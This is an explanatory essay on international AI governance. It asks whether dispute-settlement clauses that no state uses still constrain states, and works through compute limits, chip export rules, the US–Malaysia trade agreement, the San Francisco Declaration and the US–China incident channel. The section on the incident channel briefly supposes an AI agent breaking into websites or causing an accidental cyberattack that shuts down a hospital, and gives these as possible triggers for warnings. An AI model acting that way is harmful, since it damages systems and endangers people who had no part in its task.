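# Can unused dispute-settlement clauses in international AI agreements constrain states?

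## What a dispute-settlement clause does and what it means never to use one

A dispute-settlement clause is the part of an international agreement that sets out how the parties resolve a disagreement about its meaning or a claimed breach. Such clauses are common. *The Dispute Settlement Mechanisms in Major Multilateral Treaties* (Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang, 2018) examined 236 treaties for which the UN Secretary-General is depositary (the official keeper of the text) and found that 178 had one. Some dispute-settlement procedures attract a steady flow of complaints, while others attract few or none. Governments have now begun to make agreements about artificial intelligence (AI), which raises the question of whether a complaints procedure that no state uses can still change what states do.

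### What an AI agreement would limit

Developers train an AI model by running very large amounts of data through specialised chips, often for weeks or months, and they need similar chips again whenever someone uses the finished model. "Compute" is the usual word for the computing power that both activities take. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons why compute is a promising place to check on developers:

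- The most capable models cannot do without it, and the amount that goes into training them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.
- It sits in large data centres, which are hard to hide.
- A government can withhold a chip, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.
- Engineers can measure it, for instance in operations per second.
- Few companies control it. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

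An agreement could therefore limit the chips a state buys or exports, the compute used in one training run, or foreigners' access to a finished model. A developer can cut off that access as long as the model stays on its own servers. Each of these limits can be evaded to some extent. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out, for example, that a developer can rent data-centre capacity in another country.

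Suppose several states, including A, B and C, have agreed that nobody will train a model with more than a fixed amount of compute. A notices that B's largest data centre draws more power than B's declared training run should need, and suspects that B has gone over the limit.

A's options for responding depend partly on verification, meaning how parties learn, through power readings, chip counts and inspections, whether the others are keeping to the agreement. They also depend on discretion, meaning how far the agreement lets a state decide for itself whether, when or how to act. B has discretion if the text lets it decide which training runs count towards the limit. A has discretion too, because nobody can make it complain. Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang think A should have this choice, since proceedings are slow and expensive, and they note that a state with a legitimate dispute may choose not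 to use the procedure for political reasons. Finally, the agreement may contain default rules, which settle what happens if nobody acts, the parties reach no decision, or one side refuses to take part.

### From consultation to remedy

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has one of the most complete procedures for settling disputes between states. *A unique contribution*, an introductory guide from the WTO, describes how the procedure is meant to work. If the compute agreement had borrowed that design, A's case would go roughly as follows.

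1. A asks B for consultations, which last up to 60 days. B may have an innocent explanation for the power readings, or may quietly scale back.
2. If the talks fail, the two governments can ask for mediation, which at the WTO is a job for the director-general. Some other treaties send the dispute to a political body instead, such as a council of all the parties.
3. A asks for a panel of experts, which hears both sides and normally reports within six months. Either side can then appeal on points of law, which should take 60 to 90 days.
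4. The ruling takes effect unless every member, A included, agrees to reject it. This is a default rule, and a strong one. Under the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a single objection could block a ruling, so the loser could protect itself.
5. B has to bring its policy into line within a "reasonable period". If B does not, it must negotiate compensation with A, and if 20 days of that produce nothing, A can ask for permission to impose trade sanctions. Here too the default favours A, since only a consensus of the members can refuse the request.

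The steps up to the ruling should take no more than about a year, or 15 months with an appeal. B's compliance and any talks on compensation or sanctions take additional time. That wait is tolerable for a tariff, which is still in place when the ruling arrives, but it suits a compute limit badly. If B's training run takes four months, B will have the finished model long before the ruling can take effect, and a promise to respect the limit next time does not undo the training. The WTO shortens the panel stage to three months in urgent cases, such as those involving perishable goods, and a compute agreement would probably need a similar timetable as its default.

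Under some other treaties, a dispute takes longer even to reach a tribunal. Under the Tampere Convention of 1998, on telecommunications for disaster relief, one state declares in writing that a dispute exists, and six months of consultation follow. The parties may then seek an outsider's help in reaching a settlement, known as good offices, which can take another six months. If neither side seeks good offices, or if they fail, either side can request binding arbitration by a tribunal set up for the case.

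### Treaties and political declarations

All of this assumes an agreement that creates legal obligations, as a treaty does. If the compute limit is in a treaty, A can claim that B has broken international law. A political declaration, such as the closing statement of a summit, records what governments intend. If the limit appears only there, A can accuse B of breaking its word but has no treaty breach to take to court. Governments can still promise in a declaration to consult one another, and they may well keep that promise, but the procedure goes no further than consultation.

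A binding treaty may also lack a dispute-settlement clause. A quarter of the treaties that Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang examined have none, including the UN Charter. Its negotiators discussed one but dropped it because states were reluctant to give any single body the power to interpret the Charter. For any AI agreement, whether the promise is binding is therefore a separate question from whether anyone has the authority to rule on it.

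### Compulsory jurisdiction and consent

No international court can hear a case between states unless all of them have validly consented, as ELAC (2023), an Oxford research institute, explains. Domestic courts, by contrast, have power over people within the state's jurisdiction whether or not those people consent. Treaties differ in when a state gives its consent. With compulsory jurisdiction, state B consents in advance, by joining the treaty or by a general declaration, and the tribunal can later hear state A's case without asking B again. Without it, A needs B's agreement after the dispute has begun, and B can block the case by refusing.

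A clause saying that disputes "shall" go to a court may still let a state refuse. Under the Genocide Convention of 1948, the procedure is compulsory because any party to a dispute can take it to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court. The 1985 convention against apartheid in sports also says that disputes "shall" go to the ICJ, but only with the mutual consent of the states involved, so any of them can block the case. Similarly, Australia and New Zealand could not take their dispute with Japan over southern bluefin tuna to the ICJ under the tuna convention because Japan did not agree.

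States can accept the ICJ's jurisdiction by joining a treaty with a clause that provides for it, signing a special agreement about one dispute, or making a general declaration covering legal disputes with any other state that has made one, according to seven governments' *Handbook on accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (Swiss FDFA, 2014). Iceland became the 75th state with such a declaration in February 2026, according to *Iceland Recognizes ICJ’s Compulsory Jurisdiction* (Karsu, 2026). A complainant may rely on more than one of these routes. Nicaragua's case against Germany cited both states' declarations and the clause in the Genocide Convention, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)*. The Court's judgments are final and binding, and a state that wins can turn to the UN Security Council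 if the loser ignores the judgment. This would not help the winner much if the loser were one of the Council's five permanent members, each of which has a veto.

Compulsory procedures turn out to be more common than one might expect. Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang had assumed they would find few, given how many governments object to them in principle, and found them in 140 of the 178 treaties with a dispute-settlement clause. There are several reasons not to read too much into this figure for AI:

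- They count a procedure as compulsory if one side can start it alone, even if it ends in a mere recommendation. Conciliation, in which a commission proposes a settlement that neither side has to accept, makes up 16% of the total.
- In 59 of the 140 treaties, a state can opt out when it joins, and many do. Of 178 parties to the UN Convention against Corruption, 40 had opted out, including both the United States and China. China has used almost every such exit open to it.
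- Disarmament treaties, probably the closest relatives of a compute limit, usually have a dispute-settlement clause but mostly no compulsory procedure involving a third party.
- The sample, which runs to 2015, contains only treaties among many states. A deal on compute might well start as a treaty between two.

How many states are bound depends a good deal on the default rule. When a treaty binds states to a court or arbitration unless they opt out, some opt out but most stay bound. Hardly any states accept a tribunal when they have to opt in. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, for example, only 5 of the 196 parties had done so.

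### Whom an unused clause might affect

Asking whether an unused clause "works" runs together two questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether the clause restrains a state that nobody has complained about. B may keep its next training run under the limit partly because it expects that A would otherwise start proceedings. This would be an anticipatory effect, a change in behaviour caused by expecting a procedure rather than by its use.

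The other question is whether the clause protects a state that never complains. If C is a small country with few trade lawyers and no satellites, it might still benefit when A complains. *Litigating Rivalry* (Comerma, 2026), a study of WTO complaints against four major powers, describes this kind of free-riding. States often stay out of disputes in which they have a clear economic stake, because the gains from a successful case spread to many countries while each participant bears the costs of taking part.

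How far this applies to AI agreements depends on what the states have promised. If A's complaint brings B back under a compute limit, C gains as much safety as A. But if B promised to sell both of them chips or give them access to a model, B could settle with A alone and leave C with nothing. With promises like these, a small state that never complains may have little protection.

### Degrees of non-use

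"Never used" can also describe different histories. In the simplest case, no state has formally started the procedure, even by asking for consultations. State A may have been suspicious of State B for years, or not at all, and an outsider who looks only at the complaints on file cannot tell which.

A may also ask for consultations and then take the matter no further. This may be a success, since the WTO's handbook on its dispute system (WTO, 2017) lists an agreed solution, particularly during consultations, as one of the two main ways a dispute ends. The other is a ruling followed by compliance. States can also settle after a case has gone to court. Ecuador took Colombia to the ICJ over the aerial spraying of herbicides, then dropped the case when the two reached an agreement. Both said this would have been difficult, if not impossible, without the Court. But A may also stop because B refused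 to give way and A saw no point in continuing, and from outside that can look much the same as a settlement.

In the remaining case, the talks openly fail and A never seeks a ruling, or A wins one and B does not carry it out. The WTO is a current example. Kanth (2025), in *WTO: Two panels established, US again blocks AB appointments*, reported that the United States had for the 88th time blocked a proposal, by then on behalf of 130 countries, to fill the seven vacant seats on the WTO's Appellate Body. A state that loses before a panel can therefore keep the ruling from becoming final by appealing to a body with no members. At the same meeting, China complained that the United States had for years failed to implement several adopted rulings.

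Even so, the WTO procedure as a whole is well used. The WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) counts 615 disputes started by members between 1995 and the end of 2022, though only eight of them began in 2022. Complaints then picked up, and *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026) links six of the 2025 complaints to the Trump administration's tariffs. The WTO is therefore a poor model of an unused procedure, but it is useful for AI because it shows what can and cannot be learned from a record of complaints.

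### What an empty record leaves open

The number of complaints is a poor measure of breaches. Governments file when they expect enough political or economic benefit to make a case worthwhile, so Comerma regards WTO disputes as selective enforcement. Up to September 2025, members had brought 165 complaints against the United States and 11 against Russia. This does not show that the United States broke trade rules 15 times as often, partly because Russia joined 17 years later, but also because governments choose which breaches to challenge.

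The same caution applies when there are no complaints. If no party to the compute agreement ever files one, everyone may be complying, perhaps partly because they know a breach would lead to a complaint. Or several parties may be over the limit, and the others know it, but nobody takes the procedure seriously enough to start it. With compute, A may also be willing to complain but unable to see inside B's data centres. The record of complaints is identical in all these cases. Telling them apart requires other evidence of whether parties knew of breaches by others, what they did instead of complaining, and whether any government changed its plans because it expected a complaint.

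## How current agreements on chips, compute and models leave decisions to states

Most of today's agreements on AI have an empty record of complaints simply because they contain no procedure for complaining. None of the agreements below limits compute as A, B and C did in the earlier example. Governments have instead signed declarations about supply chains, trade deals with a few lines on export controls or AI, and a convention on human rights. The United States and China have also agreed to warn each other about accidents.

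None of these instruments gives a tribunal compulsory jurisdiction over compute, chips or access to models. States have one indirect route, through the WTO. Chips are goods, so a WTO member can complain when another restricts trade in them. The accused government would probably answer that its security requires the restriction.

### Six forms of discretion

A trade agreement that the United States and Malaysia signed in October 2025 contains examples of most of the ways in which a text can leave a decision to the state:

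- No obligation at all. Governments "affirm" or "recognise" something, and one that later acts differently has broken no rule.
- Soft verbs. A state has to cooperate, endeavour or explore, which it can do without achieving anything. Malaysia, for example, "shall explore" a way of screening foreign investment for security risks.
- Licensing reserved to the state. The agreement mentions export controls, but each government still grants or refuses every licence itself.
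- Undefined triggers. The United States may end the agreement if Malaysia signs a trade deal that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests", and no article defines those interests.
- Subjects excluded from dispute settlement. The two governments agreed not to challenge each other at the WTO over certain tax breaks for exporters.
- Free exit. Either side can leave on 180 days' notice without giving a reason.

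A tribunal would help with some of these problems more than others. Judges often interpret vague phrases, so they could decide what counts as an essential interest, or find that a state that did nothing had failed to cooperate. They could do nothing about subjects the parties had excluded or promises that were never binding. Free exit is a separate problem, because a state that expected to lose could leave before the ruling. WTO rulings are supposed to take about a year, and in a case of similar length the state could be out of the agreement six months before the ruling.

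### Older agreements that touch on chips or AI

In the Wassenaar Arrangement, which predates concerns about AI training, about forty governments maintain common lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses, including some electronics. Each government puts the lists into its own law and decides alone whether to license a particular export. If one participant approves a sale that another would have refused, the second can object but cannot take the matter to a tribunal, because the approval breaches no obligation under the arrangement.

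The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no limits on chips or compute. Parties that disagree about its meaning are to negotiate or choose another peaceful means, such as a discussion among all the parties. The dispute-settlement article does not let one state take another to court without the other's agreement. States also do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, so a training run for an intelligence agency could fall outside it.

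Some digital trade agreements, such as the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) that Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, let one party take another to arbitration. A panel could in principle hear a complaint about DEPA's article on AI, but under that article the parties need only endeavour to promote ethical frameworks for AI, and it is hard to see what a state would have to do to breach it. DEPA's article on where companies must locate their computing facilities is more relevant to compute, but the parties excluded it from arbitration.

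### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is a US-led initiative to strengthen technology supply chains. According to VOA (2026), the United States launched it in December 2025 with a founding declaration that Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel also signed. The State Department said at the time that the initiative aimed to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries.

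Ten participants signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026, which Tulsa Today reprinted in full. The signatories are the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They use the Trump administration's term "super intelligence", which for some of them means artificial intelligence, according to a footnote.

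The declaration's operative words are "declare our common understanding" and "affirm". The signatories declare that critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy and computer networks, needs protection. They declare the same of sensitive technology, including the goods, software and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, if its theft or transfer to "hostile actors" would give them a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. The declaration does not specify who counts as hostile, how large an advantage must be to count as meaningful, or who decides, so each government will use its own judgement.

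The text calls safeguarding these technologies a "shared endeavor", and where it mentions enforcement, it refers to cooperation on "our respective policies", so each government keeps its own. This is weaker than VOA's report that the signatories will work together to stop theft and smuggling suggests. The most concrete step is a plan for working groups. The State Department has proposed five, on subjects that include supply-chain cooperation and security.

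The text has no dispute-settlement or exit clause, and needs neither because it imposes no obligations. If Japan believed that chips were being diverted to China through another signatory, it could raise the matter in a working group or directly with that government. This could be enough between friendly governments that all want the arrangement to continue. It would help less if a signatory's complaint were about the United States, because most of the others depend on it for advanced chips.

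### The US–Malaysia agreement, clause by clause

The *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (White House, 2025) is a better test, because it is worded as a binding treaty and deals directly with export controls. Most of it concerns tariffs. Malaysia takes on a long list of obligations in return for a reduced US tariff on its goods.

The duties on technology are in Article 5.2, which requires Malaysia to cooperate in regulating trade in security-sensitive goods and to align its own rules with every unilateral US export control "in force". Malaysia must also stop its companies from weakening those controls or "backfilling", which means supplying what American companies may not. These obligations are firm, but the United States largely controls their content. The article does not settle whether "in force" includes rules made after signature. If it does,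 every new US export control changes what Malaysia has to do.

The rest of the article is less demanding. Malaysia must cooperate "with a view to" restricting its nationals' dealings with companies on US blacklists. The United States "may" take that cooperation into account when applying its own export controls. Malaysia could therefore comply with the whole article without gaining a right to any chips.

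Suppose US officials come to believe that a Malaysian data centre is renting restricted chips to a Chinese company. Under Article 7.4, events could unfold as follows:

1. The United States decides whether Malaysia is in breach. The article applies whenever a party "considers" that the other has not complied. It sets no standard of evidence, and provides for no inspection and no outside opinion.
2. The United States notifies Malaysia and seeks consultations in good faith, but only "when practicable". There is no minimum period for the talks.
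3. If it is still dissatisfied, it can take action under its own domestic law. The article does not require the response to be proportionate to the breach. It also leaves both parties free to impose extra tariffs to protect their economic or national security, or for "other similar reasons".
4. Malaysia can deny the breach, respond with measures under its own law, or ask for a change to the agreement, which the United States has to consider but need not accept. It can also leave.

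Without a tribunal, the security condition in the third step works in practice as a self-judging clause, meaning that a state decides for itself whether it qualifies for the exception. A state also decides for itself whether there has been a breach.

Article 7.4 gives Malaysia the same powers as the United States, but they are much less useful to Malaysia in practice. Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, put the country's 2024 exports to the United States at 198.65 billion ringgit, out of 325 billion in total trade between the two. A tariff dispute would threaten a much larger share of Malaysia's economy than of the American one, so the lack of a neutral judge mainly hurts Malaysia.

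The two governments might also disagree about what Article 5.2 requires. MITI says in its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) that the article "merely" provides for cooperation and that any implementation remains subject to Malaysian law. This reading has some basis, since Malaysia is to act "through its domestic regulatory process". But those words seem to describe how Malaysia will align its controls with those of the United States, and reading them as permission not to align is a stretch. A tribunal could choose between the readings, but without one, each government can keep its own until one of them acts on it.

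The exit rules also favour the side that would lose less by leaving. If Malaysia signs a trade deal with a third country that threatens essential US interests, Article 5.3 lets the United States terminate its agreement with Malaysia after consultations fail and restore its original tariff, which MITI gives as 24%. MITI is right that this does not give Washington a veto over Malaysia's trade deals, but Malaysia would have to weigh the risk of a higher tariff when negotiating with, say, China.

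### What happened after the tariff ruling

The agreement has not entered into force. The Star's *ART only comes into force after Malaysia, US exchange notices, says MITI* (2026) reported in February that both governments first had to confirm in writing that they had completed their domestic procedures. On 20 February the US Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs President Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law. MITI's *Malaysia Safeguards National Interests Following U.S. Court Decision* (2026) responded that Malaysia had signed the agreement but not ratified it.

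The ruling removed much of what Malaysia had bargained for, because a promise of a lower tariff has little value if the higher one is unlawful. On 15 March the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, called the agreement "null and void", according to The Nation's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026). Later reports were less definite. As far as they show, Malaysia had neither sent nor received a formal notice that settled the matter. It was waiting to see what the United States would do next.

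Washington then looked for other legal grounds for tariffs. It opened an investigation into Malaysian industrial policy in March, and consultations in May failed to resolve its concerns. On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed extra tariffs of up to 18%. Malaysiakini's *US proposes tariffs of up to 18pct on Malaysian goods* reported that the rate could rise to 25% if Washington is not satisfied with the outcome of consultations and Malaysia's commitments under the agreement.

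A day later Johari relied on the agreement himself, arguing in Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* that total US tariffs must stay within the 19% Malaysia had obtained by being among the first to sign. An economist cited in VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%* still described the agreement as unratified.

Washington is using a text that is not in force to judge Malaysia's conduct, and Malaysia is using the same text to claim a ceiling on tariffs. This suggests that written promises can affect a negotiation even when no tribunal can enforce them. It is weak evidence that they constrain anyone, since Washington will decide both whether Malaysia's commitments are satisfactory and what the tariff will be. Malaysia and any other interested party can submit written comments by 5 January 2027 and ask to appear at hearings later that month.

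### The licensing power that remains

While these agreements leave obligations vague, the US rules on chip exports are precise. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, writes them under domestic law and can change them quickly. Its January 2026 rule on chips for China took effect the day it appeared in the Federal Register, and the governing statute exempted it from advance notice and public comment.

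Before that rule, BIS presumed that it would refuse a licence to export Nvidia's H200 or a similar chip to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for chips below two technical ceilings, one for processing performance and one for memory bandwidth. To qualify for that review, an exporter has to meet several conditions, including these:

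- Exports must not delay orders from American customers or use up manufacturing capacity that would otherwise serve them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter ships to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment.
- The buyer has to screen its own customers, so that unauthorised users cannot reach the chips remotely.

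An exporter that meets every condition still has no right to a licence. BIS describes the policy as "discretionary", and it decides with other agencies whether to approve each application. China has no agreement under which it could complain about a refusal, apart from its general rights at the WTO. It also has some discretion, because it can decline to buy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 from China, which is trying to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

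The Commerce Department also drafted a worldwide rule, which it withdrew in March 2026. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* described a draft whose requirements depended on the size of the order. A buyer of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have received fast approval. Buyers placing larger orders would have needed permission before applying, and might have had to accept inspections by US officials. For 200,000 chips or more, the buyer would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure, and its government would have had to negotiate security assurances with Washington.

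According to Tom's Hardware, recent licences for Nvidia and Cerebras to supply the United Arab Emirates required the country to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own. A licensing agency can enforce this arrangement between states, because the United States can withhold the next licence if the Emirates invest too little. But a condition of this kind gives the Emirates no procedure for obtaining the chips or recovering their money if the United States withholds licences after they have invested.

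BIS extended its controls again on 16 November 2026, with an interim rule that covers computing power rented out by foreign data centres as well as chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 570 chips at the January rule's performance ceiling. A data centre also needs permission if it later starts such a service with chips it already has.

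The rule also requires licences for certain advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before, but the declaration gave its government no procedure for objecting.

Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that, when deciding on licences for the five countries, BIS will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well the country coordinates with BIS. It also reports that the Commerce Department will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may consider restricting imports from them.

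Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told Bloomberg on 25 November that "we will comply" (The Straits Times, *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). Malaysia had also promised to tell data-centre operators not to serve companies on the US blacklist. The economic stakes are a likely reason. The bank CIMB estimated that a six-month disruption to data centres and some postponed construction could take 0.19 percentage points off Malaysia's growth in 2027.

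This cooperation had limits. On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). If the trade agreement had been in force, Washington could have argued under Article 5.2 that Malaysia had failed to align with US export controls. Malaysia could have replied that it was following its domestic process. With or without the agreement, the United States would have decided how to respond, and it could already act through the licensing rule.

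### Access to models

Governments have promised each other even less about access to frontier models, the most capable ones. The San Francisco Declaration recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" only in its preamble and does not mention models. No signatory could use those words to demand that an American company keep a service running in its territory.

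The November rule restricts access in the other direction. According to Asianet Newsable, it covers intermediaries that train models for Chinese companies or supply models to them. A detailed national rule can therefore cut off another country's companies, while the only text that might support that country's claim to access is a general phrase in a non-binding declaration.

### The US–China incident channel

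The United States and China have no agreement that limits either country's AI development. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, after the summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in late September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for urgent communication about dangerous AI incidents. The channel is meant to keep an accident or a misunderstanding from becoming a security crisis.

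For the channel to work, each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

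These two suggestions differ widely. Suppose an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese government website but damages nothing. Triolo's trigger would call for a warning, and Chan's probably would not. Until the governments agree on a threshold, each can decide that an incident is too small to report, and the other cannot show that the decision broke a promise.

The channel was not yet operational shortly before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, VOA reported, citing Reuters. The two governments still communicated mainly through direct contact between senior officials. On the day of the meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the two sides were expected to work out the details in the following days. In a speech at the summit, Trump opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. His position does not rule out a channel for warnings, but it makes an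 outside body to supervise the channel very unlikely. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that disputes over chips and export controls also remained.

Bessent afterwards emphasised a different result. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne quoted him as saying that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" at one point and only a "major military operation" at another. An AI system that picks targets for a small drone strike might fall under the first description but not the second. Each government can choose the narrower version, and neither has a procedure for establishing which one the presidents meant.

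Even once the channel is running, a year without warnings will be as hard to interpret as a year without complaints, partly because companies may hide incidents from their own governments. The channel is also narrower than a dispute-settlement clause. It lets a state report a danger, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that a state could also use it to accuse the other of a breach and get an answer.

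The following table compares the instruments.

| Instrument | Binding force | Who decides | Dispute procedure | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Political commitment | Each government, for each export licence | No tribunal | Governments use the common lists in their own licensing |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Treaty, binding on states that ratify it once it is in force | Each party, with wide freedom on national security | Negotiation or another agreed means | No dispute known |
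| DEPA | Treaty | Each party, under a loosely worded AI article | Arbitration, but not over the location of computing facilities | No AI dispute known |
| Pax Silica and San Francisco declarations | San Francisco text creates no legal obligations | Each signatory | None in the San Francisco text | Working groups planned |
| US–Malaysia agreement | Written as a treaty, but not in force | The party that alleges a breach | Consultations "when practicable", then action under domestic law | Both governments cite it in tariff talks |
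| US–China incident channel | Agreement between leaders, with details unsettled | Each government decides what to report | None announced | Not operational in mid-November 2026 |
| US chip rules and Gulf licence terms | Binding under US law | US government | None between states in the rules themselves | In use for exports to China and the Emirates |

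## How an unused clause could change a state's behaviour

No agreement described so far has a clause giving a tribunal compulsory jurisdiction over compute, so the argument that such a clause would restrain a state rests on theory and experience with other treaties. Suppose the compute agreement between A, B and C does contain a compulsory procedure, and B is deciding whether to train a model above the limit.

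### The deterrence calculation

In the simplest account, B weighs what it would gain from a breach against what it expects to lose. It complies if

G < d × c × r × e × L

where:

- G is B's gain from breaching the agreement instead of complying with it.
- d is the chance that another party detects the breach.
- c is the chance that a party files a complaint once it has detected the breach.
- r is the chance that the tribunal then finds against B.
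- e is the chance that B actually suffers a penalty after such a finding.
- L is what B loses if it does.

In an illustrative case, B would gain 100 from the breach and lose 400 if penalised. The chances are 0.5 for detection, 0.4 for a complaint, 0.8 for an adverse finding and 0.5 for a penalty. These multiply to 0.08, so B's expected loss is only 32 and it cheats, even though the penalty is four times the gain. If the other parties were certain to complain, and a penalty followed 90% of adverse findings, the expected loss would be 144 and B would comply.

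With these numbers, no single improvement is enough. Making a complaint certain raises the expected loss to 80 if nothing else changes. Making either detection or a penalty certain raises it to 64, and a tribunal that always finds against a guilty state raises it only to 40. Negotiators who put all their effort into designing a good tribunal may therefore achieve little.

The chance of a complaint, c, is the hardest of these numbers to observe, because it describes what would happen if B breached the agreement. In the example, nobody would file a complaint if c were 1, because B would comply, or if c were 0, even though B would breach whenever it liked. Values in between are easier to rule out. With the original numbers, each breach has a one-in-five chance of leading to a complaint, so the chance of ten breaches passing without a complaint is only about 11%. But an outsider would have to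 know about the ten breaches to conclude anything from the lack of complaints.

B does not know c either, and acts on its best guess. If other states had used the procedure before, B could base its guess on how they behaved. Without that history, B may fear a complaint that A would never make, and the clause would then deter B until a state tested it. A single well-known breach that nobody challenged could change every party's guess at once.

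The probabilities also affect one another. A has little reason to bring a case if it expects no penalty to follow, so a low e tends to lower c. However, *The Cost of Credibility* (Guzman, 2002) suggests that a state may bring a case that costs more than it yields, either to build a reputation for pursuing cheats or because a powerful domestic industry would profit from the sanctions.

Tribunals also make mistakes, and one that often condemns innocent states gives every state less reason to comply. Suppose A were as likely to suspect and accuse B when B was innocent as when it cheated, and the tribunal wrongly condemned B in a quarter of the cases where it was innocent. Under the stronger version of the procedure, B would expect to lose 45 even if it complied. Cheating would add 99 to that loss, slightly less than the 100 B would gain by cheating.

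### Bargaining with the likely ruling in mind

The clause may still matter after B has breached the agreement and A has found out. Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser popularized the underlying idea in their work on divorce. Most couples never ask a judge to divide their property, but they negotiate knowing roughly what a judge would order.

Suppose A is ready to file, and both governments see a 0.8 chance that the tribunal will rule against B and, if it does, a 0.9 chance that a penalty will follow. B can expect to lose 288 if the case goes ahead, so it should prefer any settlement in which it loses less. Without the clause, A could not threaten to file, and B could refuse to talk. Guzman describes this as a change in the two sides' "threat points", meaning what each can expect if the talks fail. He argues that if negotiating cost nothing, states would always settle before the tribunal heard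 a case, but the prospect of a ruling would still shape every settlement.

Negotiation is costly in practice, and some disputes reach a tribunal. Guzman reports that between 35% and 40% of WTO cases were settled before the panel stage. He thinks a ruling can be easier for a government to accept than a compromise, because voters may see a settlement as surrender, while a government that has lost a case can tell them it has no choice.

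The disputes that end in a ruling are therefore an unrepresentative sample. Alter, in *Do International Courts Enhance Compliance with International Law?*, notes that they tend to be the hard cases in which the parties refused to compromise, and that a completely effective legal system would have no decided cases at all. She concludes that researchers judging a court must consider the settlements reached outside it as well as whether states obey its rulings. Studies of domestic courts had found such settlements similar to what the court would have decided, but she saw a need for comparable work on international courts.

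Governments can usually predict a court's ruling from its earlier decisions, but a tribunal that has never heard a case has none. The states in a dispute are therefore more likely to disagree about who would win, which makes it harder for them to settle. If state A thinks it has a 90% chance of winning while state B thinks A has a 20% chance, for example, they might find no settlement that both prefer to a ruling.

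Easy settlement can also weaken deterrence. If B expects A to drop the matter in return for a concession worth 150, B stands to lose 150 rather than 400. Even if A is certain to complain about any breach it detects, a 50% chance of detection reduces B's expected loss to 75, so B breaches the agreement and settles later. B keeps most of what it gained unless the settlement also restricts what it can do with the finished model.

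### Reputation, shared meaning and domestic officials

A state with a record of keeping its word can get more in return for its next promise. *The Design of International Agreements* (Guzman 2003) compares this reputation to collateral that a state pledges whenever it makes an agreement. A tribunal matters because outsiders often cannot tell who is at fault. If A accuses B of exceeding an agreed compute limit and B denies it, other governments may think a little less of both, so A may keep quiet. The prospect of an impartial finding makes it harder for B to rely on that uncertainty. This could be especially useful for compute, since A's best evidence might come from intelligence that it would show to a few judges but never publish.

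Accepting the clause can also improve a state's reputation from the start. A government that intends to cheat has more to fear from a tribunal, so accepting one suggests that a government means to comply. The signal is weak if the government can easily opt out later, or if nobody thinks it would want to cheat.

A dispute-settlement clause might also give the parties a clearer shared understanding of what they have promised. Negotiators who expect a third party to interpret the text have a reason to define "training run" carefully, and a government's lawyers have to ask whether a tribunal would accept their reading. But most clarification comes from cases. Alter describes how litigation settles smaller points along the way and narrows what the parties disagree about. An unused clause produces no cases, so any added clarity has to come from the drafting and from legal advice inside governments.

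B's government may comply without ever weighing the gains and losses. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that governments do not have time to reconsider every treaty whenever it applies. Officials follow the established rule as they would a domestic regulation, and opponents usually argue about what the rule means. An official who proposes breaking it outright "bears a heavy burden of persuasion". If B's licensing agency writes the compute limit into a form that every data-centre operator has to complete, the limit may constrain B even when its leaders have forgotten about the treaty.

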